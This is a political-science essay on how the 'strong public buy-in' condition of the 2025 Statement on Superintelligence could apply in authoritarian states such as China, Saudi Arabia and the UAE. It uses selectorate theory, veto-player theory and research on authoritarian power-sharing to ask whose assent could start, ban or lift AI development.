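# Whose assent matters when authoritarian states decide to build advanced AI

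## What does "public buy-in" mean where the public does not choose its rulers?

The *Statement on Superintelligence* is a one-sentence open letter released on 22 October 2025 by the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that has worked on large-scale risks from technology since 2014. It calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence", meaning AI that significantly outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. The prohibition would not be lifted until there is both a "broad scientific consensus" that developers will proceed "safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in".

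On the day of the launch, Nolan (2025), in *Prince Harry, Richard Branson, Steve Bannon, and 'AI godfathers'*, reported that the signatories included AI scientists, celebrities, policymakers and faith leaders. The Future of Life Institute's *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence*, a newsletter from the following weeks, put the count at almost 65,000, and it later passed 71,000. A few prominent signatories came from China. The Asia Business Daily's *From AI Scholars to Far-Right Figures* named two at Tsinghua University in Beijing: Andrew Yao, a winner of the Turing Award (computing's highest prize), and Zhang Yaqin, a former president of the search company Baidu. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Endorsement of the Oct 2025 Superintelligence Statement* (2025), a tally of support inside leading AI companies, lists Peng Zhang, chief executive of the Chinese developer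 z.AI, but nobody from DeepSeek or Alibaba Cloud.

The second demand, that the ban stay in force until there is strong public support for lifting it, is the buy-in condition. A declaration on a later campaign site, Stop the Race to Replace Humans' *Say No To Reckless AI*, repeats both conditions almost word for word.

The letter does not specify whose public has to buy in. It could be the world's population as a whole, each country's population separately, or only the populations of countries able to build the technology. On the first reading, the rest of the world could outvote a large country, and on the second, a small country could hold up everyone else. The letter also does not specify a method for establishing support (a poll, a referendum, a vote in parliament), a threshold at which support becomes "strong", or a body with the authority to certify that the world has reached it.

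The nearest thing to a measure is an opinion poll that the Institute released alongside the letter. In the launch press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (now dated March 2026), Hardin (2026) cited the poll as proof that superintelligence "sorely lacks" public buy-in. In the poll, 64% of respondents held that nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, and 5% supported the status quo of unregulated development. All the respondents were Americans, but Anthony Aguirre, one of the Institute's founders, described the exercise as "asking humanity if this is OK". The poll also measured support for a prohibition, but not what would count as enough support to end one.

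Even the signatories put different weight on the public. In the same press release, Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, wanted people to have "a much stronger say" in decisions about the future. Stuart Russell, the Berkeley computer scientist, called the letter "simply a proposal to require adequate safety measures", which describes only its first condition.

Some critics immediately objected to the letter's vagueness. Zvi Mowshowitz, who signed it, collected the exchange in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*. The policy analyst Dean Ball argued that any worked-out version of the policy "would not feel nice to sign", because enforcing it would take a global body with enormous power. Max Tegmark, the Institute's president, answered that people rightly demanded a ban on child labour before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". Mowshowitz defended the letter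 as a way to create common knowledge (everyone learns that everyone else is worried) and said it was never meant as draft legislation.

This seems right as a defence of signing an open letter. It works less well for a clause that is supposed to determine when a ban ends, since somebody eventually has to say whether the world has met it. The child labour analogy also breaks down here. Legislatures could define "child" later, but in a country where the public cannot remove its rulers, "public buy-in" lacks both a definition and an institution through which the public could give it.

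### Opinion without a channel

A poll does not bind anyone in a democracy either, and American politicians fairly often ignore majorities of 64%. But voters can remove them for it, and the prospect of public anger also influences people who never stand for election. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher whom Mowshowitz quotes, remembered hearing colleagues argue that they had to sell the public on advanced AI, or people would be "angry and not let us build it". Authoritarian rulers also worry about public anger and may drop a policy because they fear protests. But their citizens lack a binding channel, meaning a procedure through which a majority's refusal obliges the government to stop.

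On paper, all power in China belongs to the people, who exercise it through the National People's Congress (the national legislature) and local congresses, under Article 2 of NPC Observer's *Constitution of the People's Republic of China* (2023), an English translation of the current text. But Article 1 makes the leadership of the Communist Party the "defining feature" of the system and forbids anyone to disrupt that system. A citizen who opposes superintelligence may find an official willing to listen, but has no lawful way to vote in a different ruling party.

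Saudi Arabia's *Basic Law of Governance* (1992) offers less. Article 5 reserves the throne for sons and grandsons of the founding king, and Article 44 makes the king the final authority over every branch of the state. The king may dissolve the Shura Council, an appointed advisory assembly. Citizens have a right of petition under Article 43, which opens the court of the King and of the Crown Prince to anyone with a grievance. A petition can inform a ruler but does not oblige him to act. Public support is also hard to measure, because Article 39 prohibits expression that leads to "sedition and division", which gives Saudis some reason to be careful when a pollster asks about a royal project. The United Arab Emirates (UAE), a federation of seven monarchies, has a parliamentary body, but the UAE Government's *Government in the United Arab Emirates* describes it as "consultative".

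So on a strict reading, such countries could never meet the condition, and a worldwide ban that waited for them would never end. On a loose reading, Beijing could meet it with a single vote of the congress, since Article 2 would make that vote the people's decision. The signatories presumably intended neither reading.

Another approach is to look beyond the public and ask whose refusal would stop a project. Assent, in this sense, is open or tacit agreement by someone whose refusal would affect the decision. A general who could delay a project by objecting but chooses not to is assenting to it, whereas a shopkeeper in Chengdu who enthusiastically approves of superintelligence is only expressing an opinion.

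### Selectorates, coalitions and vetoes

*Political Institutions, Policy Choice and the Survival of Leaders* (Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues, 2002) presents a theory of how leaders stay in power, based on two groups. The selectorate is everyone with an institutional say in choosing the leader and a chance of receiving the leader's private rewards. The winning coalition is the part of the selectorate whose support the leader needs to stay in power.

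In a tennis club whose 300 members can all vote for president, the 300 are the selectorate. If it takes 151 votes to win, the 151 members who keep the president in office are the winning coalition. The president might reward them with the best court times, which are private goods because only coalition members receive them, or put up floodlights for everybody, which are a public good. In a state, the private goods are posts, contracts and protection, and the public goods include security and clean water. The central claim of selectorate theory is that the smaller the winning coalition, the more a leader relies on private goods.

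A veto player is a person or body whose agreement is necessary to change a policy. Suppose the club rents its land and needs the landowner's signature to build a new court. The landowner is then a veto player, despite having no vote for president. The 151 members can remove the president but cannot build the court without the landowner's consent. Keeping a leader in office and blocking a particular decision are separate powers, which different people may hold.

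Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues developed their theory to explain how institutions shape policy and leaders' survival. No published work seems to apply it to the buy-in condition, so any conclusions drawn from it about buy-in are inferences.

### Starting, prohibiting and lifting

"Authorizing superintelligence" can refer to three different decisions, and the people who matter may change from one to the next.

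One is the decision to start a frontier AI project, an effort to train or deploy AI at or near the most capable level then existing. A company with chips, engineers, money and electricity may be able to begin without a ruler's formal approval. Assent then mostly means that nobody stops the project, and the people whose assent matters are those who could have stopped it: an official who allots chips or power, the head of a state fund that pays for the data centre, a regulator, or a leader who could intervene personally. No public ceremony marks the start, which may not happen at a single moment.

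Agreeing to a prohibition is an act of state, and if it takes the form of a treaty the written rules identify who performs it. In China the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress decides on ratifying treaties, under Article 67 of the constitution, and the President acts on its decision. In Saudi Arabia treaties take effect by royal decree. In the UAE, according to the UAE Government's *The Federal Supreme Council*, the seven hereditary rulers ratify them together. A decision of substance there needs five votes out of seven, and the five must include Abu Dhabi and Dubai, so each of those two rulers is a veto player by law. (Whether China's Standing Committee would ever refuse a treaty that the party leadership wanted is a different matter.)

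A prohibition also depends on people who had no part in starting AI development. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, sets out what the Statement's ban could look like in practice. A coalition led by the United States and China would forbid training runs above 10^24 floating-point operations, a measure of the total arithmetic used to train a model. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s (a high-end Nvidia AI chip), about $500,000 worth in 2025, outside monitored facilities. Inspectors would at first have continuing physical access to the chips, and intelligence agencies and police would be responsible for finding them. A security service could therefore wreck the agreement by turning inspectors away or by not searching hard for chips, even if nobody had consulted it when the country's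 AI companies began their work.

No such prohibition is in force. At the United Nations in September 2026, Finland and Norway led a group of 22 states in declaring that humans must keep control of AI, while President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern it (Aguirre, *Statement*, 2026).

Of the three decisions, the buy-in condition applies only to lifting the prohibition. The Statement does not require public support for imposing the ban or for the projects already under way. Lifting the ban would also involve a different set of decision-makers. A veto protects whatever policy is in place. Today the ruler of Dubai could, on paper, keep the UAE out of a treaty. Once the UAE had joined, the same power would let him keep it in, if leaving took another vote of the same kind. Scher and colleagues would give control of the agreement to an Executive Council whose initial members are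 the United States and China, and they deliberately limit the number of parties needed to modify it. A Gulf ruler whose signature helped to make the ban worldwide might therefore have no say in ending it. Scher and colleagues also expect that the halt could last for decades, in which case many of those who agreed to it would be out of office or dead.

A ban can also end in a less orderly way, when a government restarts work in secret. Lifting the ban is then no different from deciding to start. A small circle makes the choice, and nobody outside it is in a position to ask about buy-in of any kind.

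### Whose assent, and where

The party or royal leadership comes first among the groups whose assent plausibly matters, since it appoints most of the others. The military's assent may matter because it commands force and would be a major user of advanced AI. The security services' assent may matter because they protect the ruler and would have to tolerate or carry out the inspections. How many groups matter besides the leadership depends on the kind of regime. In a personalist regime, an autocracy in which one leader controls appointments and policy unchecked by any party or military body, only one person's assent might matter.

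The last candidate is the technical elite: senior scientists, expert advisers and heads of AI companies with access to political leaders. Some of its members in China speak openly about the danger. Tsinghua University's Institute for AI International Governance (2026) reported that its dean, Xue Lan, and Zeng Yi, who heads a Beijing institute for AI safety, joined American scholars on Capitol Hill on 30 April 2026 to warn of existential risks from AI. Zeng also argued that safety should come first with superintelligence, in an interview excerpted by China Daily and conducted by a commentator for *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper. This is good evidence that these people are being heard, but assent in the sense above also requires that their refusal would have consequences. Peng Zhang of z.AI could presumably decline to build superintelligence at his own company, but his signature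 does not commit other companies, such as DeepSeek.

China is included as a case because a prohibition without it would achieve little. Scher and colleagues place most frontier development in the United States and China, and estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. Beijing has also shown an interest in international rules. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a collection by the institute where Scher and colleagues work, cites a Global AI Governance Initiative from 2023 and an action plan from July 2025, both from the Foreign Ministry. Proposing international governance commits Beijing to much less than accepting a prohibition would, but it does add diplomats to the people who influence whether China accepts one.

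The Gulf monarchies have a weaker claim to be building at the frontier. They matter partly because, as Scher and colleagues argue, a halt has to cover every country or the next closest developer will carry on, and states with public money to spend on chips and data centres could help create that developer. Campaigners have noticed them too. Soon after the Statement came out, the Future of Life Institute was advertising for a representative in the UAE. The monarchies are also a useful contrast with China because ruling families hold power there instead of a party, and some of the rules about who must agree are unusually explicit. The UAE publishes the voting rule of its Federal Supreme Council but keeps the deliberations confidential, so outsiders can learn which rulers could block a treaty but not whether any of them tried.

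## How does selectorate theory explain whom a ruler must satisfy?

An outsider can learn from a constitution whose signature a treaty needs, but it is a much poorer guide to whom a king or a general secretary must keep content to stay in office. Bruce Bueno de Mesquita, Alastair Smith, Randolph Siverson and James Morrow built selectorate theory to explain whom rulers must satisfy. Their 2002 article already contains the core model, and *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003) gives the fullest version.

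Selectorate theory assumes that a leader wants above all to stay in power, and then to have as much of the state's revenue as possible left over to spend freely. Real leaders may also have an ideology or care about the public, but the model doesn't require either.

### Why a challenger's promises are worth so little

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues (2002) model politics as a game that repeats indefinitely. In each round, the leader has a fixed revenue, picks a coalition from the selectorate, and announces how much to spend on public goods and how much on private goods for each coalition member. The leader keeps the rest. The challenger then picks a coalition and makes a rival offer out of the same revenue, and the members of the selectorate choose between the two. The leader falls only if the leader's coalition shrinks below W, the number of supporters needed to stay in power, and at least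 W people back the challenger. The winner delivers the promised goods, and the next round begins.

A challenger cannot credibly promise defectors lasting rewards, because he needs them only for the round in which he takes power. If his promises were reliable, he could offer to hand out the whole revenue for ever, and the leader would have to match him. Once in power, he chooses the people he likes best for his permanent coalition. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues call this liking "affinity", and it covers anything from personal friendship to a shared ideology. The leader's affinities are public knowledge, but the challenger's become known only once he is in office, when it is too late for a defector to go back. A defector therefore has no better chance of a lasting place than anyone else in the selectorate. That chance is W/S, the number of places divided by the number of candidates.

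A simplified example shows how the size of the winning coalition (W) affects loyalty. Suppose revenue is 1,000, the selectorate has 1,000 members, and the leader hands out everything as private goods. If W is 10, each coalition member gets 100. A member who helps a challenger into office has a 1% chance of a permanent place, and so can expect 1 per round from then on (100 times 1%). If W is 500, each member gets 2 and can also expect 1 under a challenger (2 times 50%). The expected amount is the same because a bigger coalition has more places but smaller shares. However, a member who defects stands to lose 99 per round in the small coalition and only 1 in the large one.

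This leaves out two things. A challenger can pay defectors handsomely in the first round, and a leader has no reason to hand out everything if her supporters would stay for less. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith (2008), in *Political Survival and Endogenous Institutional Change*, gave a formula that covers both. If one ignores public goods and treats every unit of money as equally valuable, the leader survives as long as

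z/(1 − δ) ≥ R/W + [δ/(1 − δ)] × (W/S) × z

where z is what a member receives each round, R is the revenue, and δ is the weight, between 0 and 1, that people give to the next round compared with this one. The left side is the value of staying with the leader indefinitely. The right side is the challenger's opening bribe, for which he can use the entire revenue, plus a W/S chance of a place in every later round. With δ at 0.9, a leader with a coalition of 10 has to pay each member only about 10 per round, and she keeps roughly 900 of the 1,000. A leader with a coalition of 500 pays each member about 0.36 and keeps roughly 820. Her supporters' fear of exclusion is worth money to her, and it is worth more when W/S is small.

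The size of the coalition also affects whether its members prefer private or public goods. Suppose the 1,000 could instead buy a public good worth 5 to everyone in the country. A coalition of ten would much rather have private goods worth 100 to each member, but a coalition of 500 would prefer the public good because each member would get only 2 in private goods. Members are indifferent when W is 200 and prefer private goods when it is smaller. Public goods also do little to keep members loyal, since defectors still enjoy them whoever is in charge.

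A leader would like to depend on a small coalition drawn from a huge selectorate. *Political Competition and Economic Growth* (Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues, 2001) gives the Soviet Union as an example. Almost any Soviet citizen had some tiny chance of rising to prominence, so the leadership could easily replace anyone disloyal. By contrast, when Richard I of England died in 1199, the selectorate for his successor consisted of 197 barons and the pope. In a group that small, a member of the old king's coalition has a fair chance of a place in the next one, so a ruler has to give him more to keep him.

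By the same reasoning, the princes of a Gulf monarchy should cost their ruler more per head than the officials of a mass communist party. This inference from the model ignores how much easier oil makes it to pay them. The model also implies that members of a small coalition have far more power over the ruler as a group than individually. A Soviet leader could replace one minister fairly easily, but would have been in serious trouble if most had deserted at once.

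This assumes that a coalition member's seat is safe while the leader lasts. In *The Logic of Political Survival Revisited*, Zeilberger (2024) objected that Stalin, Mao and Saddam Hussein all purged their inner circles, and reworked the model so that members are as unsure of having a seat under the incumbent as under the challenger. The leader then loses her advantage and has to match the challenger's best offer, which leaves nothing for herself. Zeilberger regards the two versions as extremes and places most regimes between them. China's inner circle was stable under Hu Jintao, who left the party largely intact, but Xi Jinping's anti-corruption campaign has put many senior officials in prison.

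The theory implies that insiders may gain from permitting a purge, provided they survive it, because insecurity raises the price of their support. This seems too simple, because a purge also frightens people, and fear of arrest may well keep potential defectors in line at less expense than payments do.

### Adding the threat of revolution

In the 2003 version of the theory, people outside the selectorate hardly matter. They can work less if taxes rise too far, but they cannot overthrow the ruler. The 2008 model by Bueno de Mesquita and Smith adds a revolutionary who promises, perhaps insincerely, to remake the state along democratic lines. Residents decide whether to join the revolution. Joining requires sacrifice, and the chance of success depends partly on goods the government supplies, such as a free press, free speech and freedom of assembly, because these help people organise.

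Public goods make life better and so weaken the motive to rebel, but they also make rebellion easier. A leader under threat can appease people by providing more of these goods or suppress them by providing fewer. Her choice depends partly on the size of her coalition and partly on where her money comes from. A government that lives on taxes needs a productive population, so cutting public goods costs it revenue, while income from oil and foreign aid continues regardless. In their statistical tests, Bueno de Mesquita and Smith found that governments with such "free" resources responded to revolutionary pressure by cutting public goods and tended to become more authoritarian, while governments without them did the reverse. If this holds for the Gulf, its rulers have less need to heed their publics than a government that depends on taxing them.

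Bueno de Mesquita and Smith later argued that a leader who fears an uprising should widen the coalition to win people over, while a leader who fears a coup should purge it. They tested this in *Institutional Change as a Response to Unrealized Threats* (2022), using yearly data on many countries. They first estimated each leader's risk of revolution and of a coup from the leader's health and time in office, the economy and the existing institutions. They then checked whether those risks predicted changes in coalition size (W) over the following years. The estimated risks predicted such changes at least as well as actual coups and revolutions did, which fits the idea that leaders act before a coup or revolution happens. When both risks were high, institutions became unstable and the direction of change was hard to predict.

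In selectorate theory, illness threatens a leader's hold on power because coalition members stay loyal in exchange for continued rewards, which a dying leader cannot guarantee. Robert Mugabe kept the Zimbabwean army and elite on his side for decades while the economy collapsed. They turned on him when his health was failing and his wife looked likely to succeed him.

### The statistical dispute

The 2003 book tested the theory with regressions, which estimate how an outcome varies with one factor while holding others constant. It covered dozens of outcomes, including government spending, economic growth, literacy, corruption and war, and found that larger coalitions went with better results on almost every outcome. Moving from the smallest coalition to the largest appeared to cut adult illiteracy by 20% to 40% and add nearly 13.5 years to life expectancy.

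Clarke and Stone (2008), in *Democracy and the Logic of Political Survival*, reran these tests and found a mistake in the method. The book's figures for W came largely from a standard index of democracy, and the two correlated at about 0.8. To show that coalition size mattered in its own right, the tests had to control for democracy. But the control they used was only the part of the democracy score that W and S could not account for, which attributed to W all the variation it shared with democracy. Clarke and Stone proved algebraically that this gives the same estimate for W as leaving democracy out altogether.

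After the correction, the coefficient on W in the test on government spending as a share of the economy went from +2.32 to −4.47, meaning that larger coalitions now went with lower spending. Of the 70 coefficients that Clarke and Stone re-estimated, 28 lost statistical significance and another 5 were significant in the wrong direction. The original procedure had exaggerated the effect of coalition size in 64 of the 70. The illiteracy estimates were about three times too large, and the life expectancy estimate was more than four times too large, which would leave a gain in life expectancy of less than three and a half years. When Clarke and Stone used a different measure of W/S, taken from research on elections, 2 results supported the theory, 10 contradicted it and 17 were not significant.

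Morrow, Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, who developed the theory, replied in the same issue of the journal with *Retesting Selectorate Theory* (2008). They accepted the criticism of the method but rejected the conclusion. They ran new tests on 31 public and private goods, this time controlling directly for the elements of democracy that are not part of W. Coalition size had the predicted effect, and a statistically significant one, for 28 of the 31. For 25 of them, it explained more of the variation than the other elements of democracy did.

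This is a respectable recovery, but the data are still weak. In the original tests, winning coalition size (W) could take only five values and selectorate size (S) only three, and the authors called their measures "crude and primitive". The argument may also be circular. *Winning Coalition Size and Economic Performance* (Hanson and Gallagher, 2012) pointed out that the theory counts political rights among the public goods that large coalitions bring. But having a large coalition mostly means that many people have a real say over who governs, which already requires political rights.

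### Is China's coalition small or large?

The newer index of W is much finer. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith built it from Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem), a project based at the University of Gothenburg that asks experts to rate their countries. It averages four ingredients:

- how autonomous the body that oversees elections is;
- how autonomous opposition parties are;
- how hard it is to form a party;
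- whether succession runs through a family, the military or a single party.

*A new indicator of coalition size* (Bueno de Mesquita and Smith, 2022) then rescales the result to run from 0 to 1 and compares this indicator with eight common measures of regime type on 30 measures of government policy. The indicator generally did better, even among non-democracies alone.

China, Saudi Arabia and the UAE should all score near the bottom on these ingredients, because none has an autonomous opposition party and a party or a family controls the succession in each. A low score would mean that outsiders cannot compete for a place in the coalition, but it would not show whether the ruler depends on 5 people or 500. The score might not change after a purge either, because a general secretary could replace half the top leadership without changing anything about elections, parties or the formal route to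 the succession.

Direct estimates of coalition size give a very different picture. *Behind the Throne* (Knutsen, Dahlum and colleagues, 2025) draws on about 1,000 country experts to describe who has supported some 2,000 regimes since 1789. It defines a support group as people who back the regime and whose desertion would substantially raise its chance of losing power. The experts rated the size of the whole coalition on a five-step scale, from about 1% of the population or less to more than 30%, and a statistical model turned the ratings into scores from −3.9 to 2.9. China in the 2000s scores around 1.7, slightly above the median democracy at 1.6, while autocratic monarchies average −0.3.

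So China has either a tiny coalition or one as large as a typical democracy's. Much of the gap comes from the definitions. Selectorate theory counts the people who keep a particular leader in office, whereas Knutsen and colleagues count the groups that keep the system going, which can include a whole social class with no part in making policy. The Communist Party would be in danger if the urban middle class turned against it, but an accountant in Shanghai still has no say over who becomes general secretary. The expert counts are therefore better evidence about which groups a regime has to avoid angering than about whose agreement a leader needs.

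The experts did not always agree on who belonged to a regime's support coalition. For Saudi Arabia in 1997, they split evenly on whether the military did. Knutsen and colleagues point out that such a split may reflect a group's middling influence rather than bad coding. They also found so much variation within each type of autocracy that they warn against guessing a coalition's size from the type.

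These data also bear on the theory's claim that leaders last longest with small coalitions. *Coalitions of Regime Supporters and Regime Survival* (Kiflemariam and Knutsen, 2026) summarises research on the same dataset that found that regimes with larger and more diverse coalitions survive longer. An otherwise average regime with one support group has about a 10% chance of breaking down in a given year, compared with less than 4% for a regime with ten or more. This does not strictly contradict selectorate theory, because leaders can fall while their regimes carry on. A larger coalition seems to protect against popular uprisings but not against coups, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's main claim that narrow coalitions are more vulnerable to coups. The chance that insiders will remove a ruler evidently depends on more than how many supporters the regime has.

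### Same size, different policies

The most damaging criticism for this report's question comes from specialists in authoritarian politics. In *Authoritarian Survival, Resilience, and the Selectorate Theory*, Gallagher and Hanson (2013) objected that the model gives all members of the selectorate identical preferences and so "assumes away politics itself". In the model, a general, a banker and a provincial party secretary all want the same mix of public and private goods, and nobody favours heavy industry over exports or the city over the countryside. Replacing every member of the coalition would therefore change nothing as long as its size, W, stayed the same.

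They tested the point against East Asia's economic growth. By the book's own measures, the Philippines should have grown considerably faster than Taiwan or South Korea between 1950 and 1970, but it grew more slowly. China, Vietnam and North Korea had identical, unchanging scores for W and S for almost the whole period the data cover. Yet China went from famine under Mao to decades of rapid growth, Vietnam followed a similar course, and North Korea stayed poor.

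Gallagher and Hanson attribute the differences to who was in the coalition. In Taiwan and South Korea, a narrow alliance of the state and industry repressed labour while investing in education and infrastructure. Both governments faced a communist rival that claimed their territory, and neither had natural resources to live on, so looting the country would not have kept them in power for long. A Gulf ruler with oil has been under less of this pressure. In China, Deng Xiaoping and his allies brought in provincial officials who stood to gain from reform, without enlarging the political elite, and the party began to judge local officials by economic growth and foreign investment. Vietnam's reformers divided provinces in a way that raised the share of reformers on the party's Central Committee. The committee also grew, but Gallagher and Hanson think the reformers' larger share mattered more.

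Gallagher and Hanson's 2013 chapter also objects to the revolutionary extension. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith treat schools and clinics as part of the same package as free speech, so a leader must supply more of both or less of both. That rules out expanding social services while restricting speech, the combination for which China is best known. Between 1997 and 2001, China's state-owned companies laid off more than 30 million people, and many observers expected serious unrest. The government expanded welfare payments and often gave striking workers their back pay, but it arrested strike leaders. Protests rarely spread between workplaces. Writing about China with George Downs, Bueno de Mesquita attributed the party's survival to its skill at providing goods that help growth while withholding those that help people organise. Gallagher and Hanson note that this explanation does not use the selectorate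 or the winning coalition.

In 2015 the pair went further in *Power Tool or Dull Blade?* and questioned whether the concepts of selectorate and winning coalition apply to many autocracies at all. In a democracy, electoral rules determine the size of both groups. Where formal rules for choosing a leader are missing or make no difference, it is unclear what makes someone a member of the selectorate or how many supporters a leader needs. The idea of a selectorate came from Susan Shirk's 1993 book on the politics of economic reform in China. She argued that the Central Committee has some influence over the leaders who select its members. Another China scholar, Yang, replied that she had neglected retired party elders and the military. If specialists on a single well-studied country disagree about who belongs, a value for W from a worldwide index deserves little trust.

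Defenders of the theory can fairly answer that it describes average tendencies, which a handful of fast-growing dictatorships cannot refute. Gallagher and Hanson admit that it would be premature to dismiss the theory because of their comparison of growth rates. They also accept that the Communist Party's long survival fits the prediction for a tiny coalition drawn from a large selectorate. But the buy-in condition concerns particular decisions in a few states, where an average is not much help. For example, the measured value of W in China was about the same during famine as during the economic boom.

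The argument about promises does not depend on the regressions. It still gives a plausible reason why insiders who dislike a policy may stay loyal to the ruler who adopts it, at least where they expect to keep their positions. Predicting what those insiders would accept requires knowing who they are as well as how many there are. A coalition of provincial officials whose promotion depends on growth will want different things from an equally small coalition of generals or princes.

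## Does keeping a ruler in power give someone a veto over AI policy?

Even a complete list of the people who keep a ruler in office would not show which of them could stop an AI project. A general whose troops guard the capital belongs to the winning coalition because the ruler would probably fall without him, but nobody may ever ask his opinion about training a large AI model. By contrast, a project may be unable to start without the signature of the head of the government office that allots scarce AI chips, but the ruler does not depend on her and can quickly replace her with someone who will sign.

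The general could try to veto the project by threatening to withdraw his support unless the ruler stops it. The ruler might not believe him, because a member of a small winning coalition has a great deal to lose. The general would presumably save such a threat for something he cared about deeply, such as his own command. The official, who has fewer options, can delay the paperwork and hope that someone more powerful takes up the cause.

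### How vetoes protect the existing policy

Tsebelis (1995), in *Decision Making in Political Systems*, set out the theory of veto players. Some have a veto under a constitution, like the US Senate. Others have one because of the political situation, like a party that could bring down a coalition government by leaving. Tsebelis (2002), in *Veto Players*, used the theory to compare countries. Italy has a parliamentary system with many parties and the United States has a presidential system with two, but both have many veto players, so he expected large policy changes to be difficult in both. Britain and Greece each had a single veto player, so their policies could change quickly.

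Suppose a scale from 0 to 10 describes how permissive a country's AI policy is, where 0 is a ban on all advanced AI research and 10 is no restrictions. Three veto players want the policy at 3, 6 and 9. Each accepts any change that leaves the policy no further from his preferred point than it is now.

Suppose superintelligence is banned, and the policy is at 2 on a scale where superintelligence becomes legal at 5. Three players must all agree to any change, and each accepts only policies at least as close to his ideal as the current one. The player who wants 3 accepts nothing above 4, while the players who want 6 and 9 both accept any increase up to 10. All three therefore agree only on increases up to 4, so the ban survives even though two of them want to lift it. If the ruler removes the first player and abolishes his post, the other two can agree on increases up to 10, which is enough to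 legalize superintelligence.

Now suppose there is no ban and the policy is at 8. The players who want 3 and 6 would like to tighten it, and the player who wants 9 would like to loosen it. Any change would move the policy further from what at least one player wants, so no change passes. The cautious player could have kept an existing ban in force but cannot get a new one adopted.

No policy between 3 and 9 can change while the players at those two points keep their vetoes. Removing the player at 6 would not change the result, whether the policy starts at 2 or at 8. The distance between veto players can therefore matter more than their number. Tsebelis also considered how much the members of a collective veto player, such as a party, agree among themselves.

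Veto players protect whichever policy already exists. Tsebelis's example is government borrowing, where having several veto players will keep deficits high in a country used to high deficits, such as Italy, and low in a country used to low ones, such as Switzerland. More veto players would likewise make a ban on superintelligence harder for campaigners to win, but also harder to lift.

The person who makes the proposals, whom Tsebelis calls the agenda setter, also affects the result. With the ban at 2 and all three players present, the player who wants 3 would propose 3, and the player who wants 9 would propose 4, the most that both of the others would accept, so the choice of proposer moves the policy by only one point. Without the player who wants 3, the outcome could be anywhere from 6 to 9, depending on who proposes. An autocrat who decides what his colleagues discuss therefore gains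 in two ways from getting rid of a veto player, because fewer people can refuse his proposals and his control of the agenda has more effect on the outcome.

A veto can block an AI project only if the project needs someone's agreement. Where a company may already lawfully train a more capable model, it can do so without any change in policy, and a veto player can block only a new restriction. Vetoes can also be traded. Michael Munger, who reviewed Tsebelis's book for the Independent Institute, compared a veto to a property right that its holder can exchange for favours. A minister who thinks superintelligence is dangerous might let a project through in return for a bigger budget elsewhere, so his assent would not be evidence that he approved of the project.

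Munger complained that economists had understood the basic idea for decades, but he thought extending it to non-democratic systems was perhaps the book's most important achievement. He also recalled seventeenth-century Poland, where a single noble could end a session of parliament and void everything it had done, much as one small country could hold up the rest if every country had to agree.

### When allies can hold a ruler to a bargain

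Veto players are harder to find in a dictatorship because the written rules are less reliable. Gehlbach, Sonin and Svolik (2016) cite a count of leadership changes in dictatorships between 1946 and 2008. About two-thirds of these changes broke official rules or established conventions, and almost half involved the military. If the rules often fail to settle who governs, they may well be a poor guide to who can refuse permission for a data centre.

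In *The Politics of Dictatorship*, Frantz and Ezrow (2011) suggest that a policy in a dictatorship needs at least the tacit support of the leader and of the elite coalition that keeps the leader in office. They treat the leader as an individual veto player and the coalition as a collective one, so its members hold a veto only as a group. In 1981, members of Argentina's military junta overthrew their leader, Roberto Viola, because he had opened talks with union leaders and brought civilians into the cabinet. An officer who objected on his own would have had to persuade the others or accept Viola's decisions.

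Milan Svolik's *Power sharing and leadership dynamics in authoritarian regimes* explains when the threat of removal works. A dictator and his allies share power, but he can use his position to take more than they agreed to, for example by putting his own people in charge of the police. No independent court will enforce the bargain, so the allies' main protection is to threaten a coup.

The allies' threat to remove a dictator restrains him only if they can detect a breach, are able to remove him, and are willing to try. Breaches are hard to detect because much of what a dictator does is secret, and a routine reshuffle can look much like a power grab. The penalty for a failed plot may be death, so when a breach is small, keeping quiet is usually safer. A dictator can therefore take power in small steps, each of which leaves his allies less able to resist the next. Svolik calls a dictatorship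 "contested" while the allies can still threaten the leader and "established" once they no longer can. By then the leader is a personal ruler, and the people around him may keep their titles but cannot refuse him anything.

A secret AI project would be an especially hard breach to detect. A leader could run it from his own office under a dull name, and colleagues without technical knowledge might not understand its purpose even if they saw the budget. This is an inference from Svolik's argument, which is about power-sharing in general.

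Formal bodies can make detection easier. Boix and Svolik (2009) point out that even dictatorships without a legislature or a party often keep a ruling council or politburo that may restrain the leader. Regular meetings let members compare what the leader told each of them. If the leader stops calling meetings, they can take that as a warning.

A seat on such a body is not enough, however. *Credible Power-Sharing and the Longevity of Authoritarian Rule* (Magaloni, 2008) uses a simple game to show why. A potential rival first decides whether to build an organisation that could challenge the dictator. The dictator then decides whether to offer him a concession, such as money or influence over policy, and the rival decides whether to rebel. If the rival has stayed loyal and built nothing, he cannot win a rebellion, so the dictator would give something up for no gain by offering a concession,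 and he offers none. This gives loyal allies a reason to build an organisation that could threaten him.

Magaloni's solution is a party that controls appointments and that members expect to last. The dictator gives up some of his freedom to choose officials, and members stay loyal because they can expect better posts later. In her account, however, members don't get a veto over policy. They share in the spoils of office but have to vote for the agenda the central leadership sets. A provincial party secretary could have a secure career under this bargain and still have no say over AI.

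Power-sharing can return after a personal ruler dies. PRI (2022) summarised research by Leber and colleagues on China's "old guard", senior figures with long experience and their own networks of loyal subordinates. After Mao's death, a power-sharing arrangement formed and lasted for over three decades. The old guard could restrain a leader, but generally only if they trusted one another enough to act together.

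### One ruler or several

Frantz and Ezrow look at whether a regime's elites belong to a common organisation and whether they control the security forces. Officers in a military junta usually do both. Senior party members can coordinate through the party but seldom command troops. A personalist ruler's followers generally do neither, and they compete for his favour. Frantz and Ezrow therefore expect military leaders to be the easiest to remove and personalist leaders the hardest.

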